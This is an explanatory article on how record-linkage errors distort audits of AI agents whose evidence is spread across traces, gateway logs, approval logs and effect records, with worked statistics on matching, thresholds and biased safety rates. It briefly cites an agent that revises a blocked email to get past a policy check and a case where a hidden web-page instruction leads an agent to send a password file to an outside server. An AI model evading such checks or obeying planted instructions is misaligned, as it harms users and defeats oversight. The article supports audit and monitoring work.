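# How linkage errors distort audits of AI agent behavior assembled from multiple logs

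## The logs behind an agent audit and what it means to link them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and other software carries them out until the task is finished. A tool call is a request to run code, use a service or change something outside the model. Tool calls let an agent answer a customer or repair a program, but the agent can also delete the wrong file or pay the wrong person. An audit checks afterwards what the agent did, whether a person had permitted it and what harm it caused.

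The evidence for that check usually sits in several systems. The agent's own software keeps a record, and a network proxy, an approval tool and the services the agent changed may keep their own. If all these records share an identifier, joining them is a simple lookup. Otherwise, the auditor has to decide from times, names and amounts which records concern the same event. Statisticians call this record linkage, and epidemiologists have long relied on it to join hospital records with one another and with death registers. Linkage can join records that don't belong together or miss records that do, and either error affects every figure computed from the joined file. Most of what researchers know about these errors comes from medical data, and direct evidence from agent logs is recent and limited.

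### One refund and the systems that record it

Suppose a customer-service agent refunds $40 on an order. An auditor looking for the reason would naturally start with the trace, the record of the run that the agent's own software writes, because it can include the customer's message and the text the model produced before the refund. What the trace includes depends on settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for trace records, requires little more in a tool-call record than the type of operation. It recommends an identifier for the call "if available" and makes the arguments and result opt-in, since they may contain sensitive information. Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, says that tracing is off by default and that, once it is on, prompts and tool inputs are still redacted unless the user changes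 further settings. With settings like these, the trace might show a call to a refund tool at 14:03 but not the order or the amount.

Even a full trace from tools of this kind captures only the events that the agent framework exposes, as *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the agent schedules a job and the operating system runs it after the agent has exited, the trace records the scheduling but not the run.

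The gateway log comes from a proxy that the agent's requests pass through. Some proxies sit between the agent and the model, and others between the agent and its tools. Only the second kind handles the refund request itself, and its log typically records the request's time, destination and credential, and whether it succeeded. This log is a useful check on the trace because a different component writes it, but it contains little about why the agent made the request or who asked for it.

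The approval system's log should show that a person allowed the refund. Claude Code logs an "accept" or a "reject" when it determines whether a tool may run, but an "accept" can also come from a standing rule, from a script that the company installed, or because the software treats the tool as inherently safe. In the interactive version, when a user grants file-editing access for the rest of a session, the log lists the user as the source of that one decision and marks later edits under the grant as automatic. An auditor counting human approvals has to decide whether to include those later edits. Decisions are easy to link to results in this product because both carry the same call identifier. Without the identifier, matching them by the tool's arguments could fail, since the permission step can rewrite a tool's input before the tool runs.

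Many agent systems record approvals less well than this. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. Between these two steps, a policy check blocks the first version of the email, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a human approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the query and the sent email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy.

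The payment service carries out the refund and writes an effect record, an entry in its own system with the order, the amount, the time and the account that made the request. This record is the best evidence of whether money moved, but it is weaker evidence of what requested the refund. According to AWS, entries in CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud, record whether a request was made with a user's own credentials, with temporary credentials for a role, or by another Amazon service. That information narrows down the account but does not by itself identify a specific agent run, let alone the call within it.

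Last, the auditor can compare the environment before and after the run. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used such a comparison as a third source beside the trace and the gateway log. The software around the model wrote one call identifier into both of those logs, so they joined exactly, while the end state carried no identifier and had to join on what each action had done. It also forgets. If the agent refunds an order and a later step reverses the refund, the final balance contains no sign of either. Theodoro recorded sessions in which later tasks deliberately corrected, reverted or deleted earlier work, and in those the end state held no row for 38% to 41% of the actions. (An action can also be missing from every log at once, and then no linkage will bring it back.)

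### Why the identifiers do not line up

In the refund example, each system issues its own identifier. The trace has a call number, the gateway a request number, the approval tool a ticket number and the payment service a refund number. An identifier is meaningless outside the system that issued it unless someone arranged in advance to pass it to another system.

Claude Code can attach a standard trace header to its requests to the model, so that the records on both ends can be joined. By default, it omits the header when requests go through a custom proxy address, because some proxies reject headers they do not recognize, and it does not send the header to third-party model providers. A company that has set up its own gateway, partly to get better records, therefore loses the shared identifier until someone changes a setting. Claude Code's events also share keys with the session transcripts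 saved on disk, but Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions and that any release can break a join on those fields.

Researchers have tried to work around the gap at the level of the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a system that captures the model's prompts and responses along with the machine's processes and system calls, then joins the two streams. Bao and colleagues note that it matches them by process ancestry, closeness in time and similarity of arguments, and that a time window doesn't help when the effect comes hours or days after the request. Their own system attaches an identifying label to the files and network connections an agent touches, and the label travels with them. This design is better for delayed effects, but how often the labels spread too far or get lost is still unknown. Bao and colleagues tested two cases and left the measurement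 of link accuracy to future work.

Logs are also harder to link when different organizations own them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that when agents from different organizations interact, each organization can log its own side, but the records stay there unless the parties have built a way to join them. Nian and colleagues add that people routinely copy agent output into reports, emails and ticketing systems, which strip the metadata that could have tied it to a run.

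Shared credentials cause a different problem, because the log contains an identifier but it points to the wrong party or to too many. AWS warns on its security blog that developers often let agents run on the developers' own administrator credentials or on shared roles. If an agent then deletes something, the service's log attributes the deletion to the developer or to everyone who holds the role. Reid and colleagues describe the same failure for agents that serve several people without logging whom each task was for. A small change can fix this. For one of its agent products, AWS attaches the individual user's identity to a role that all users share, so that each event can be traced to a person, but this works only if the role's policy permits it.

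Finally, a request can bypass a log. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) observed in *Tracing the Messy Middle* that coding agents running on a subscription login leave no gateway record. A trace entry from such an agent has no matching record in the gateway log, so any matching rule should leave it unlinked.

### The figures an audit computes

Most audits are meant to reduce all this to a few numbers, mainly about state-changing calls. Theodoro defines these as tool calls that change the environment or send data out of it, so reading a file does not count. Each number depends on a particular join.

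| Figure | Definition | Records that must join |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved-action rate | State-changing calls with no human approval, divided by all state-changing calls | Calls with approvals |
| Incident rate per call | Calls that led to a recorded harm, divided by all calls | Harm or effect records with calls |
| Incident rate per session | Sessions with at least one such call, divided by all sessions | Harm or effect records with calls, and calls with sessions |
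| Total number of harmful actions | Distinct actions that led to a recorded harm | Every log that contains such actions, with every other |

A session is one continuous run of an agent, usually made up of many tool calls, and the incident rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per call or per session. If 100 sessions of 50 calls each contain ten harmful calls in total, the rate per call is 0.2% however those calls are distributed. The rate per session is 1% if all ten occur in one session and 10% if they occur in ten different sessions. An auditor who cannot tell which calls belong to the same session can compute only the rate per call.

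Even a count of harmful actions requires linking the logs, because the same action can appear in more than one. If the trace, the gateway log and the payment service log each contain 20 harmful actions, the true total could be anywhere from 20, if all three recorded the same ones, to 60, if none overlap.

The unapproved-action rate counts calls that lack an approval. No system records that nobody approved a call, so the auditor looks for an approval and, if there is none to be found, counts the call as a violation. Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when someone checks a rule against a log: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the question is undecidable because the log lacks a field that the rule needs. A simple rate has no category for the third outcome, so when an approval exists but the auditor fails to find it, the rate counts an undecidable case as a violation.

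### Matches and links

From here on, a match is a pair of records that truly belong together, whether or not the audit joined them, and a link is a pair that the audit joined, rightly or wrongly. Every possible pair of records falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is a match and whether it is a link.

| | The records belong together (a match) | The records do not belong together |
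|---|---|---|
| **The audit joined them (a link)** | Correct link | False link |
| **The audit did not join them** | Missed link | Correctly left apart |

Linkage precision is the share of links that are true matches, and linkage recall is the share of true matches that the audit linked:

precision = correct links / (correct links + false links)

recall = correct links / (correct links + missed links)

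*A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) gives real counts from English national hospital records, in which a mother's delivery and her baby's birth are separate entries with no common identifier. Requiring exact agreement on details such as the hospital, the mother's age and the baby's sex linked 42% of the babies to a mother. Using more variables and a scoring method that tolerates some disagreement raised that to 98%. Checking whether the links were right required data from outside the linkage. The researchers had such data for 15 obstetric units, whose own systems kept the health-service numbers of mother and baby on a single record, giving them 72,817 babies with a known mother.

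| | Mother and baby belong together | They do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linked** | 71,884 | 636 | 72,520 |
| **Not linked** | 933 | roughly 5 billion | |
| **Total** | 72,817 | | |

Precision is 71,884 / 72,520, or 99.1%. Recall is 71,884 / 72,817, or 98.7%. Of the 933 missed links, 297 involve babies the algorithm linked to no mother, and 636 involve babies it linked to the wrong woman. Each of those 636 mistakes counts twice, as a false link and as a missed link to the right mother. When every record has exactly one true partner, every false link also produces a missed link.

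The fourth cell is an estimate that comes from pairing every baby with every mother. It is so large that a program that linked nothing would still classify more than 99.99% of all pairs correctly, so nobody should judge a linkage by that percentage.

Audits can also report the share of records that were linked, here 72,520 of 72,817, or 99.6%. Harron and colleagues call this the match rate, an unfortunate name because it counts all links, including wrong ones. It is popular because linkage software can calculate it without knowing the true matches, whereas the precision and recall above relied on those 15 obstetric units. For the same reason, it doesn't measure whether the links are right. An algorithm can always raise it by accepting worse links. If each baby had a different mother and a program assigned the mothers at random, one to each baby, the match rate would be 100%, but on average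 only one baby would have the right mother.

Linkage errors are also more common in some kinds of records than others. Gestational age was missing from 12% of the correctly linked baby records, about 64% of those linked to the wrong mother and nearly 80% of those left unlinked. Nobody has shown the same pattern for agent logs in these terms, but a call record with its arguments blanked out is much like a birth record with no gestational age, and such calls probably link less well than the rest.

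The maternity example makes linkage errors look easier to detect than they are in an agent audit. Every baby has a mother, so any unlinked baby is an error. Calls and approvals are more like patients and a death register, a case that Harron and colleagues single out because many records there should stay unlinked. Some calls really did go ahead without approval, and the auditor does not know how many, because that is what the audit is meant to find out.

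### A deployment with known answers

It is easier to work out how linkage errors change a safety figure when the truth is known. The following case and its numbers are invented.

A company's agents make 100,000 state-changing calls in a month. People approved 99,000 of these, each with a separate approval, and nobody approved the other 1,000, so the true unapproved-action rate is 1%. The gateway log records the calls and a separate system records the approvals, but the two share no identifier. The approval system also handles approvals for the company's human staff, so the auditor can't count the unapproved calls by subtracting total approvals from total calls. The auditor has to match individual calls to approvals, and there are 99,000 correct matches to find.

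Two auditors, A and B, link the same logs. A makes no mistakes. B pairs each approval with the next call of the right type. For example, a manager approves a refund at 14:02, the agent makes a different refund ten seconds later without approval, and the approved refund goes out a minute after that. B links the approval to the unapproved refund and leaves the approved one with none. Suppose the worst case, that this happens with all 1,000 unapproved calls, and that every other link is correct.

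| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls linked to an approval | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Correct links | 99,000 | 98,000 |
| False links | 0 | 1,000 |
| Missed links | 0 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 100% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 100% | 99.0% |
| Calls reported as unapproved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, truly unapproved | 1,000 | 0 |

Both auditors linked 99% of the calls, and both report an unapproved-action rate of 1%, which is correct. B's precision and recall are about as good as those of the maternity records. Yet a manager had approved all 1,000 calls on B's list of unapproved calls. The 1,000 calls that nobody approved are among B's linked records, each matched to an approval that belongs to another call.

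## How records are matched when they share no identifier

Auditor B's rule, which pairs each approval with the next call of the right type, uses two facts about each record and ignores the rest of the log. Statisticians instead clean the fields so that the files are comparable, rule out most of the possible pairs, compare the remaining pairs field by field, score them, and then choose the links. A match lost at an early step usually stays lost, so the cleaning deserves as much care as the scoring.

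### Cleaning the fields and aligning the clocks

Two logs can describe the same refund without sharing a single value. The trace might show a call to "issue_refund" for 40.00 at 14:03 local time, while the payment service shows an event named "refund.created" for 4000 cents at 12:03 UTC. The auditor has to work out which fields correspond and convert them to the same units. The auditor also needs an up-to-date table for translating tool names between logs. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026), a study of how to link attacks spread over several agent sessions, lists changing tool categories, missing tool events and inconsistent timestamps among the reasons its method might work less well on real logs than on the generated logs in its tests.

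Matching records by time is harder because each machine stamps its records using its own clock. *Tracing and Metrics Design Patterns for Monitoring Cloud-native Applications* (2025) warns that traces can show events in the wrong order and with the wrong durations, and recommends tools such as Jaeger that adjust for clock differences. But those tools work on records that already carry one another's identifiers.

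Without identifiers, the auditor can still use the fact that no message is received before it is sent. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) builds this rule, which goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, into its definition of causal order. Suppose traffic was so light when a request went out that there is no doubt which two records belong together. If the timestamps show the gateway receiving the request 0.3 seconds before the agent sent it, the gateway's clock must be at least 0.3 seconds behind the agent's. If the agent's software logged the response 0.5 seconds after the gateway logged sending it, the gateway's clock is at most 0.5 seconds behind. A few such pairs can narrow this range enough to correct the offset, as long as the clocks do not drift much between them.

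One can also compute the mean delay between two logs before linking any records, because the average difference between paired timestamps equals the difference between the two logs' average timestamps. *CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to link requests inside microservices, the small programs that together serve one web request. For an auditor, the same subtraction gives the mean delay plus the offset between the two clocks. The method requires every event in one log to have a counterpart in the other, but some calls have no approval. If 1% of a month's calls had no approval and those calls all fell on the last day, the two averages would differ by more than three hours even with perfect clocks and instant approvals.

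### Restricting the candidates

The invented company from the previous section has 100,000 calls and 99,000 approvals, which makes 9.9 billion possible pairs. Nearly all of them are implausible, such as a refund on the 3rd paired with permission to delete a file on the 28th. Blocking removes them with little computation. The auditor sorts both files into groups by a few reliable fields and compares records only within a group. Grouping by ten types of action and by each hour of a 30-day month gives 7,200 groups. If the records are evenly spread across them, about 1.4 million pairs remain as candidates.

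For agent sessions, *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* recommends splitting them into blocks by customer organization, tool family and time window, because the number of pairs to score grows with the square of the number of sessions. Blocking can also make the links more accurate, since comparing every pair in large files may produce many false links by coincidence (Kamat, Shan and Gutman, 2023, *Bayesian Record Linkage with Variables in One File*).

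Because blocking compares records only within the same group, it misses any match whose records fall into different groups. Binette and Steorts (2022), in their review *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, stress that later steps inherit the errors of blocking and cannot undo some of them. With hourly groups, an approval at 13:59 and its refund at 14:01 are never compared. The auditor can fix this by running a second pass with the hours shifted by 30 minutes, or by replacing the fixed hours with a time window around each record. A wrong value in a blocking field is harder to repair. If the approval system files a refund under "account change", no time window will recover the match.

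### How many false candidates a time window lets in

Suppose the auditor takes a call from the trace and looks for its partner in the gateway log within a window of width w. Other calls that look the same arrive at an average rate λ. The expected number of false candidates in the window is then

μ = λw

With 2 similar calls per second and a half-second window, the expected number of false candidates, μ, is 1. If the calls arrive randomly and independently, the number of false candidates, K, follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!.

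Say the true partner is in the window too, and the auditor has nothing else to go on and picks at random. With K false candidates the pick is right with probability 1/(K + 1). Averaging that over the Poisson distribution gives

P(right) = Σ e^(−μ) μ^k / (k! (k + 1)) = (1 − e^(−μ)) / μ

If a record has no true partner, every candidate match for it is false. The probability that it has at least one candidate is 1 − e^(−μ).

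| Similar calls | Window | μ | A random pick is right | A record with no partner finds a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per second | 0.1 s | 0.2 | 91% | 18% |
| 2 per second | 0.5 s | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 per second | 2.5 s | 5 | 20% | 99% |
| 1 per minute | 10 min | 10 | 10% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row is closer to the case of human approvals, which can come minutes before the action. Even with only one similar call a minute, time alone is almost useless for matching, and practically every unapproved call will have an approval for a different call close to it in time.

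The table overstates how accurate matching is in a busy system, because agents retry and send several calls in parallel, so their calls come in bursts rather than at random moments. If an agent averages 2 calls a second but makes all of them in a tenth of the time, the rate inside a burst is 20 a second. A half-second window within the burst then has μ = 10 instead of 1, and a random pick is right 10% of the time.

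The true partner may also lie outside the window. The improvement in the table from narrowing the window from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds depends on the partner always arriving within 0.1 seconds. Suppose instead that the delay between the two records is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.2 seconds. A window that opens at the call and lasts 0.1 seconds then catches only 39% of the true partners, and a random pick is right in 36% of all cases. A 0.5-second window catches 92%, and the pick is right in 58% of cases. With these delays and this traffic, the best width is a little under 0.4 seconds, and even then the pick is right in only 60% of cases.

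Clock error makes this worse. A constant offset moves every window to the wrong place, and an offset larger than the window can exclude every true partner. If the offset varies by up to 0.2 seconds either way, a 0.1-second window has to grow to 0.5 seconds to keep the same partners. At 2 calls a second, that brings μ back up to 1.

Matching on another field does help. If only one in 50 similar calls has the same amount, requiring the amount to agree cuts λ from 2 a second to 0.04. With a half-second window, μ drops to 0.02, and the auditor picks the right record 99% of the time. This works when both logs include the amount and record it correctly. If either log sometimes omits the amount or gets it wrong, the auditor needs a way to weigh agreement on one field against disagreement on another.

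### Scoring a pair

In 1959, the geneticist Howard Newcombe and his colleagues linked Canadian marriage and birth records without a shared identifier, even though spellings varied and no field was fully reliable. As Binette and Steorts recount, they computed how much more likely the observed agreements were if two records belonged together than if they did not, and linked the pair if the ratio was high enough. The method found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the method into a formal theory in 1969, and most probabilistic linkage still builds on it.

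The theory needs two probabilities for each field:

m = the probability that the field agrees, given that the records are a match

u = the probability that the field agrees, given that they are not

The auditor decides what counts as agreement between two values. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* gives the example of birth years no more than one year apart, and timestamps can likewise agree if they are within half a second of each other. The auditor can also define several levels of agreement, as Kamat and colleagues do for fields in general, with one level for timestamps within 0.1 seconds, another for those within 0.5 seconds, and so on.

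By Bayes' theorem, an agreement multiplies the odds that the pair is a match by m/u. A disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). If the fields err independently of one another, the auditor can multiply the ratios of all the fields together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

weight of an agreement = log2(m/u)

weight of a disagreement = log2((1 − m)/(1 − u))

log2(odds after comparing) = log2(odds before) + sum of the weights

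When weights are base-2 logarithms, each extra point doubles the odds that two records match. Agreement on a field adds a lot of weight when matching pairs almost always agree on it and other pairs almost never do.

This example compares one pair of agent records, using invented probabilities. The agent's transcript and the gateway log each contain 1,200 model requests from the same ten minutes, and each request in one has exactly one match in the other. The auditor compares the time, the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and the model's name. The times agree if the gateway record falls in the half second after the transcript entry. An unrelated gateway record has a 0.5/600, or 1 in 1,200, chance of falling in that half second.

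| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, within 0.5 s | 0.95 | 0.00083 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Token count, exact | 0.90 | 0.002 | +8.8 | −3.3 |
| Model name | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.9 | −3.3 |

The model name adds less than one point because half of all unrelated pairs agree on it. If the pair agrees on everything, the total is 19.9, a ratio of about 975,000 to 1. A transcript entry has one true partner among 1,200 gateway records, so the odds before comparing were 1 to 1,199. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives about 813 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015) explain the same conversion for medical records in *Probabilistic record linkage*.

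If the model names differ and the rest agrees, the weight is 15.6 and the probability of a match is still 98%. If the gateway did not log the token count, the auditor can give that field a weight of zero, which lowers the total to 11.1 and the probability to 64%. If both logs have a token count and the counts differ, the weight is 7.8 and the probability is only 15%.

The auditor rarely knows m and u beforehand. Software can estimate them from the unlinked files using expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the probability that each pair is a match and re-estimating m and u from those probabilities. The weights can also depend on which value the records share. Binette and Steorts note that two records sharing the name Xander are more likely to match than two sharing the name John. Similarly, a shared token count of 48,317 is better evidence of a match, if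 that count is unusual, than the shared token count of a standard opening prompt that every session sends.

The independence assumption is the weak point, and I'd expect agent logs to violate it often.

If the agent retries a call, for example, by resending the same prompt to the same model within half a second, the retry's gateway record agrees with the original transcript entry on all three fields and also scores 19.9. The formula then gives both gateway records odds of 813 to 1 of matching that entry, although at most one of them can be the right match.

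### The threshold and the trade between the two errors

Three fields that each either agree or disagree can form only eight patterns, which the weights rank. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* describes probabilistic linkage as a ranking of all the exact rules an auditor could have written by hand. The threshold sets how far down the ranking the auditor goes. If the auditor links every pair over the threshold, the expected results for the ten minutes above are as follows.

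| Pairs accepted | Correct links | False links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields agree | 975 | 1 | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Also those where only the model name differs | 1,026 | 2 | 99.8% | 85.5% |
| Also those where only the token count differs | 1,134 | 601 | 65.4% | 94.5% |
| Also those where only the time differs | 1,186 | 2,038 | 36.8% | 98.8% |

The strictest rule misses almost a fifth of the matches and makes practically no false links, which is typical of exact rules. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* explains that any recording error or missing value can break an exact agreement, while unrelated records seldom agree on everything by chance. Allowing model names to differ adds almost no false links here, but allowing token counts to differ adds 108 correct links and 598 false ones. Whether missed matches or false links do more damage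 depends on the figure the audit is computing.

Fellegi and Sunter's procedure uses two thresholds: the auditor links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a person for review. They proved that, for any chosen pair of error rates, setting the thresholds on the likelihood ratio leaves the fewest pairs to review. Binette and Steorts report that linkages in practice do not achieve the model's theoretical error rates because its assumptions fail. For the 1990 US census, the staff who matched records to a follow-up survey set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs.

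### Choosing links with a one-to-one rule

The method so far judges each pair separately, so it could link one gateway record to three transcript entries. If every record has at most one true partner, the auditor can prevent this by allowing each record only one link. This rule also removes most of the 598 false pairs with different token counts, because such a pair can remain only if neither record has a better-scoring link to its true partner. About 14.5% of records have no such link, so roughly 0.145 × 0.145 × 598, or 13, of these false pairs remain.

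The rule gives less protection against false pairs when a record has no true partner. Such a record has no better link to replace the false one, so the false pair survives whenever the other record also lacks a better link. This happens 14.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% when both records have true partners. In an approval audit, the records with no true partner are the calls that nobody approved. The rule also causes errors when one record has several true partners, as when a manager approves a batch of calls.

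An easy way to link each record to at most one other is to take the highest-scoring pair, remove both records and repeat. Suppose transcript entry A scores 10 with gateway record 1 and 9 with record 2, while entry B scores 9 with record 1 and 2 with record 2. Taking the best pair first links A to 1 and leaves B with 2, for a total of 12. Linking A to 2 and B to 1 gives 18 and is more likely to be correct. An algorithm that maximizes the total score finds this arrangement but takes more computing time.

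Matching also needs a rule for ties, where several candidate records have equal weight. *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* describes a study that linked hospital admissions to laboratory records and kept the earliest laboratory record in a tie. That was sensible because the researchers counted only one infection per admission. When an agent retries an action, however, the earliest record may be of a failed attempt.

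### How accurate timing can be

The best measurements of linking by time come from microservices. *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024) used timestamps and a map of which services call which to reconstruct which incoming request had caused which outgoing ones. It learned the usual delays from the data and chose the links jointly. On benchmark applications, its accuracy was 93%, compared with 70% for the best existing method tested. On production data from Alibaba, compressed in time to simulate heavier traffic, its accuracy was between 80% and 99%.

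They also tried two simpler rules, and both lost accuracy quickly as the load rose and requests overtook one another. One rule paired requests in order of arrival. The other matched each outgoing request to the most recent unassigned incoming one within a time window, which is close to what Auditor B did.

Phan and colleagues found the same dependence on load with a faster method. The method links the easiest requests first and removes them from the candidates for the harder ones. With 250 to 500 requests in progress at once, 98% of the links were correct. Above 1,000, accuracy was a little over 90% for one service and 88% for another. In about 60% of the errors, the correct candidate scored lower on timing than the one the algorithm chose, so a better search would not have fixed them.

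These results are probably optimistic for an agent audit. The delays inside a microservice are short and regular, and the researchers knew which calls each request should produce. In an agent's logs, an approval can come seconds or hours before the action, and some actions have no approval.

### Two systems that link agent logs

*AgentSight* matches model responses to system events by process ancestry, time and arguments such as file names, web addresses and commands. For time, it uses a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after each response. A second language model then checks the joined record for anything suspicious.

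Filtering by process tree removes everything on the machine that the agent did not start, but it doesn't separate agents that share a process. If six agents in one process each got a response every five seconds, the 500 milliseconds before an event would contain on average 0.5 responses from the other five agents. Picking at random among the responses in that window would be right 79% of the time, and matching arguments would improve on that. The window can also miss delayed events. One of the paper's benchmarks had the agent compile a repository, which took about 92 seconds, so much of the compiler's activity probably came long after any 500-millisecond window had closed.

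The paper states that its signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but it doesn't report how many of the links were correct. Its evaluation covers the slowdown, which averaged 2.9%, and three case studies. In one, a hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to send a password file to an outside server. The system reduced 521 events to 37 and flagged the attack, so the joined record was good enough to expose it.

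*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks every file the agent's processes write and every process that later reads such a file. Because these marks replace a time window, a link can survive a long delay. When a process that the agent started exits, the system also links the parent process to whatever the exited process had touched, whether or not any data passed between them. Cui, Gu and colleagues deliberately accept false links here in order to miss fewer true ones.

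Hou and colleagues linked gateway records to the transcripts that coding agents save on disk. Their rule joins two records if the timestamps fall within a small window and the model names and token counts agree. Over 93 days they collected 6,775 requests from the transcripts, but only 91 had gone through the gateway. The other 6,684 ran on subscription logins and had no gateway record to match. The gateway averaged about one record a day, so false candidates must have been rare unless the requests came in bursts. This makes the deployment a weak test of how the rule would perform on a busy gateway.

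In a separate trace of 60 requests, the gateway sent every request to a model called MiniMax-M2.7, while the transcript recorded claude-sonnet-4-6, the model the agent had asked for. A rule that compared these two names would have missed all 60 matches. A gateway can log the requested model next to the one it used, and the auditor should select the requested name for comparison during the cleaning step. The value m = 0.95 used for the model name in the weights above would be badly wrong for this gateway.

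Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they had not measured how often their rule is wrong. They call for counting false, missed and ambiguous links against a labeled sample before anyone relies on the joined records.

### Attribution with the identifiers removed

Sometimes the timestamps are missing too, and only a text that several agents wrote together remains. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, reports "agent-level attribution" of 21.51% to 24.45% after all agent identifiers were removed, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the baselines. The original experiment measured something other than the share of records that an auditor could still assign to the right agent, although the figures look like that share.

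In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model transcripts of failed runs and asked it to name the agent that annotators had marked as responsible. With identifiers in the transcripts, the model was right 33% to 54% of the time. With the identifiers removed, the transcripts contained no agent names, so the baselines could hardly score above zero. A method in which each agent hides a statistical signal in its choice of words, and the auditor holds the keys to detect it, scored 21.51% to 24.45%. That score depends on working out both who wrote what and whose mistake caused the failure, and only the first task resembles linkage.

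The same paper also reports a more relevant measure, the share of tokens assigned to the agent that wrote them. With the hidden signal, this share was 82% to 87%. Language models guessing from the text alone got 19% to 32%, not far above chance for groups of four to six agents. A statistical model that compared each passage with a typical sample of each agent's writing reached 73% to 77% without any hidden signal. The hidden signal is more accurate, but every agent has to embed it while writing, so an auditor cannot add it to a finished run.

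## How missed and false links change a safety rate

Auditors sometimes use a link only to fill in a detail, such as which model version made a call. In other cases, they use it to classify the call, counting it as approved if it links to an approval or as harmful if it links to a report of harm. The same linkage errors can quadruple one of the resulting figures while barely changing another.

### What the auditor reads into a link

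Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, classify the effects of linkage error by how an analysis uses its links. An analysis may treat the presence or absence of a link as information, as when a link to a death register means that a patient died. It may also include only records that link, as in a study of blood clots that covers only people found in both flight and hospital records. They also consider whether errors can split or merge the units being counted, which matters more for sessions than for single calls. An agent audit can use links in all of these ways.

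| Use of the link | Agent example | Effect of a missed link | Effect of a false link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link is the finding | A call with no linked approval counts as unapproved | An approved call counts as unapproved | An unapproved call counts as approved |
| The link supplies a detail | Each call takes its model version from the trace | The version is missing | The version may be wrong |
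| The link decides what to include | The audit covers only refunds that link to an agent's call | An agent's refund drops out | A refund by human staff may get in |

The first row covers misclassification, where missed and false links push the rate in opposite directions. The second row covers missing or wrong data, and the third covers selection.

One join can serve several of these uses, and a linkage error affects only those for which it changes the value taken from the link. Suppose an approved refund is linked to the approval of a different refund. The auditor still correctly counts the refund as approved, but any measure of how long managers take to approve refunds will include a wrong waiting time. Doidge and Harron describe a similar case, in which a dead patient is linked to someone else's death record, so the data correctly show that the patient died but give the wrong date.

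How often a false link gives a call the wrong value depends on how common the value is. Suppose a new model version makes 5% of all calls, and 1,000 calls are falsely linked to random trace entries. About 950 of those calls came from the old version, and 5% of them get an entry from the new version. The other 50 came from the new version, and 95% of them get an entry from the old one. Only about 95 of the 1,000 calls end up with the wrong version, but these include nearly all of the 50 from the new version. This is why Doidge and Harron expect analyses of rare conditions to suffer more from linkage error.

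Analysts often drop records with missing details, which turns missing data into selection. The rate stays about the same if the dropped records resemble the rest. Suppose agents made 10,000 refunds, of which 200, or 2%, exceeded a limit. If the linkage misses 5% of them at random, the rate among the linked refunds is still about 2%. But over-limit refunds might wait longer for a manager and fall outside the time window more often. If the auditor links 95% of the ordinary refunds and 70% of the over-limit ones, the audit covers 9,310 ordinary refunds and 140 over-limit ones, and the rate drops to 1.5%. The auditor could not detect this bias from the overall recall, which is 94.5%.

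### How the errors enter the unapproved-action rate

For the unapproved-action rate, the link is the finding. Three quantities determine what the auditor will report:

π = the share of calls that nobody approved

a = the share of approved calls that the auditor fails to link to any approval

b = the share of unapproved calls that the auditor links to another call's approval

The auditor flags every call that has no link. Unapproved calls make up a share π of the total, and the auditor flags all of them except those with a false link, which gives π(1 − b). Approved calls make up the remaining 1 − π, and the auditor wrongly flags a share a of them. The observed rate r is the sum:

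r = π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a

In the invented deployment, nobody approved 1,000 of the 100,000 calls. Take a = 3% and b = 10%.

| | Flagged as unapproved | Linked to an approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody approved** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **A person approved** | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 3,870 | 96,130 | 100,000 |

The audit reports 3.87%, almost four times the true rate of 1%. Only 900 of the 3,870 flagged calls, or 23%, are genuine.

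Nearly all of the excess comes from a, because there are 99 approved calls for every unapproved one. An extra percentage point of a raises the reported rate by 0.99 points, while an extra point of b lowers it by 0.01. A safer deployment wouldn't look much safer, because the audit would still report 3.09% if only 0.1% of the calls lacked approval.

The two errors balance when πb = (1 − π)a, which gives a true rate of a/(a + b), here 23%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when it is above. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same pattern for language models that label online content. The true rate in a reasonably well-run deployment will usually be far below this point, so an audit will usually overstate it.

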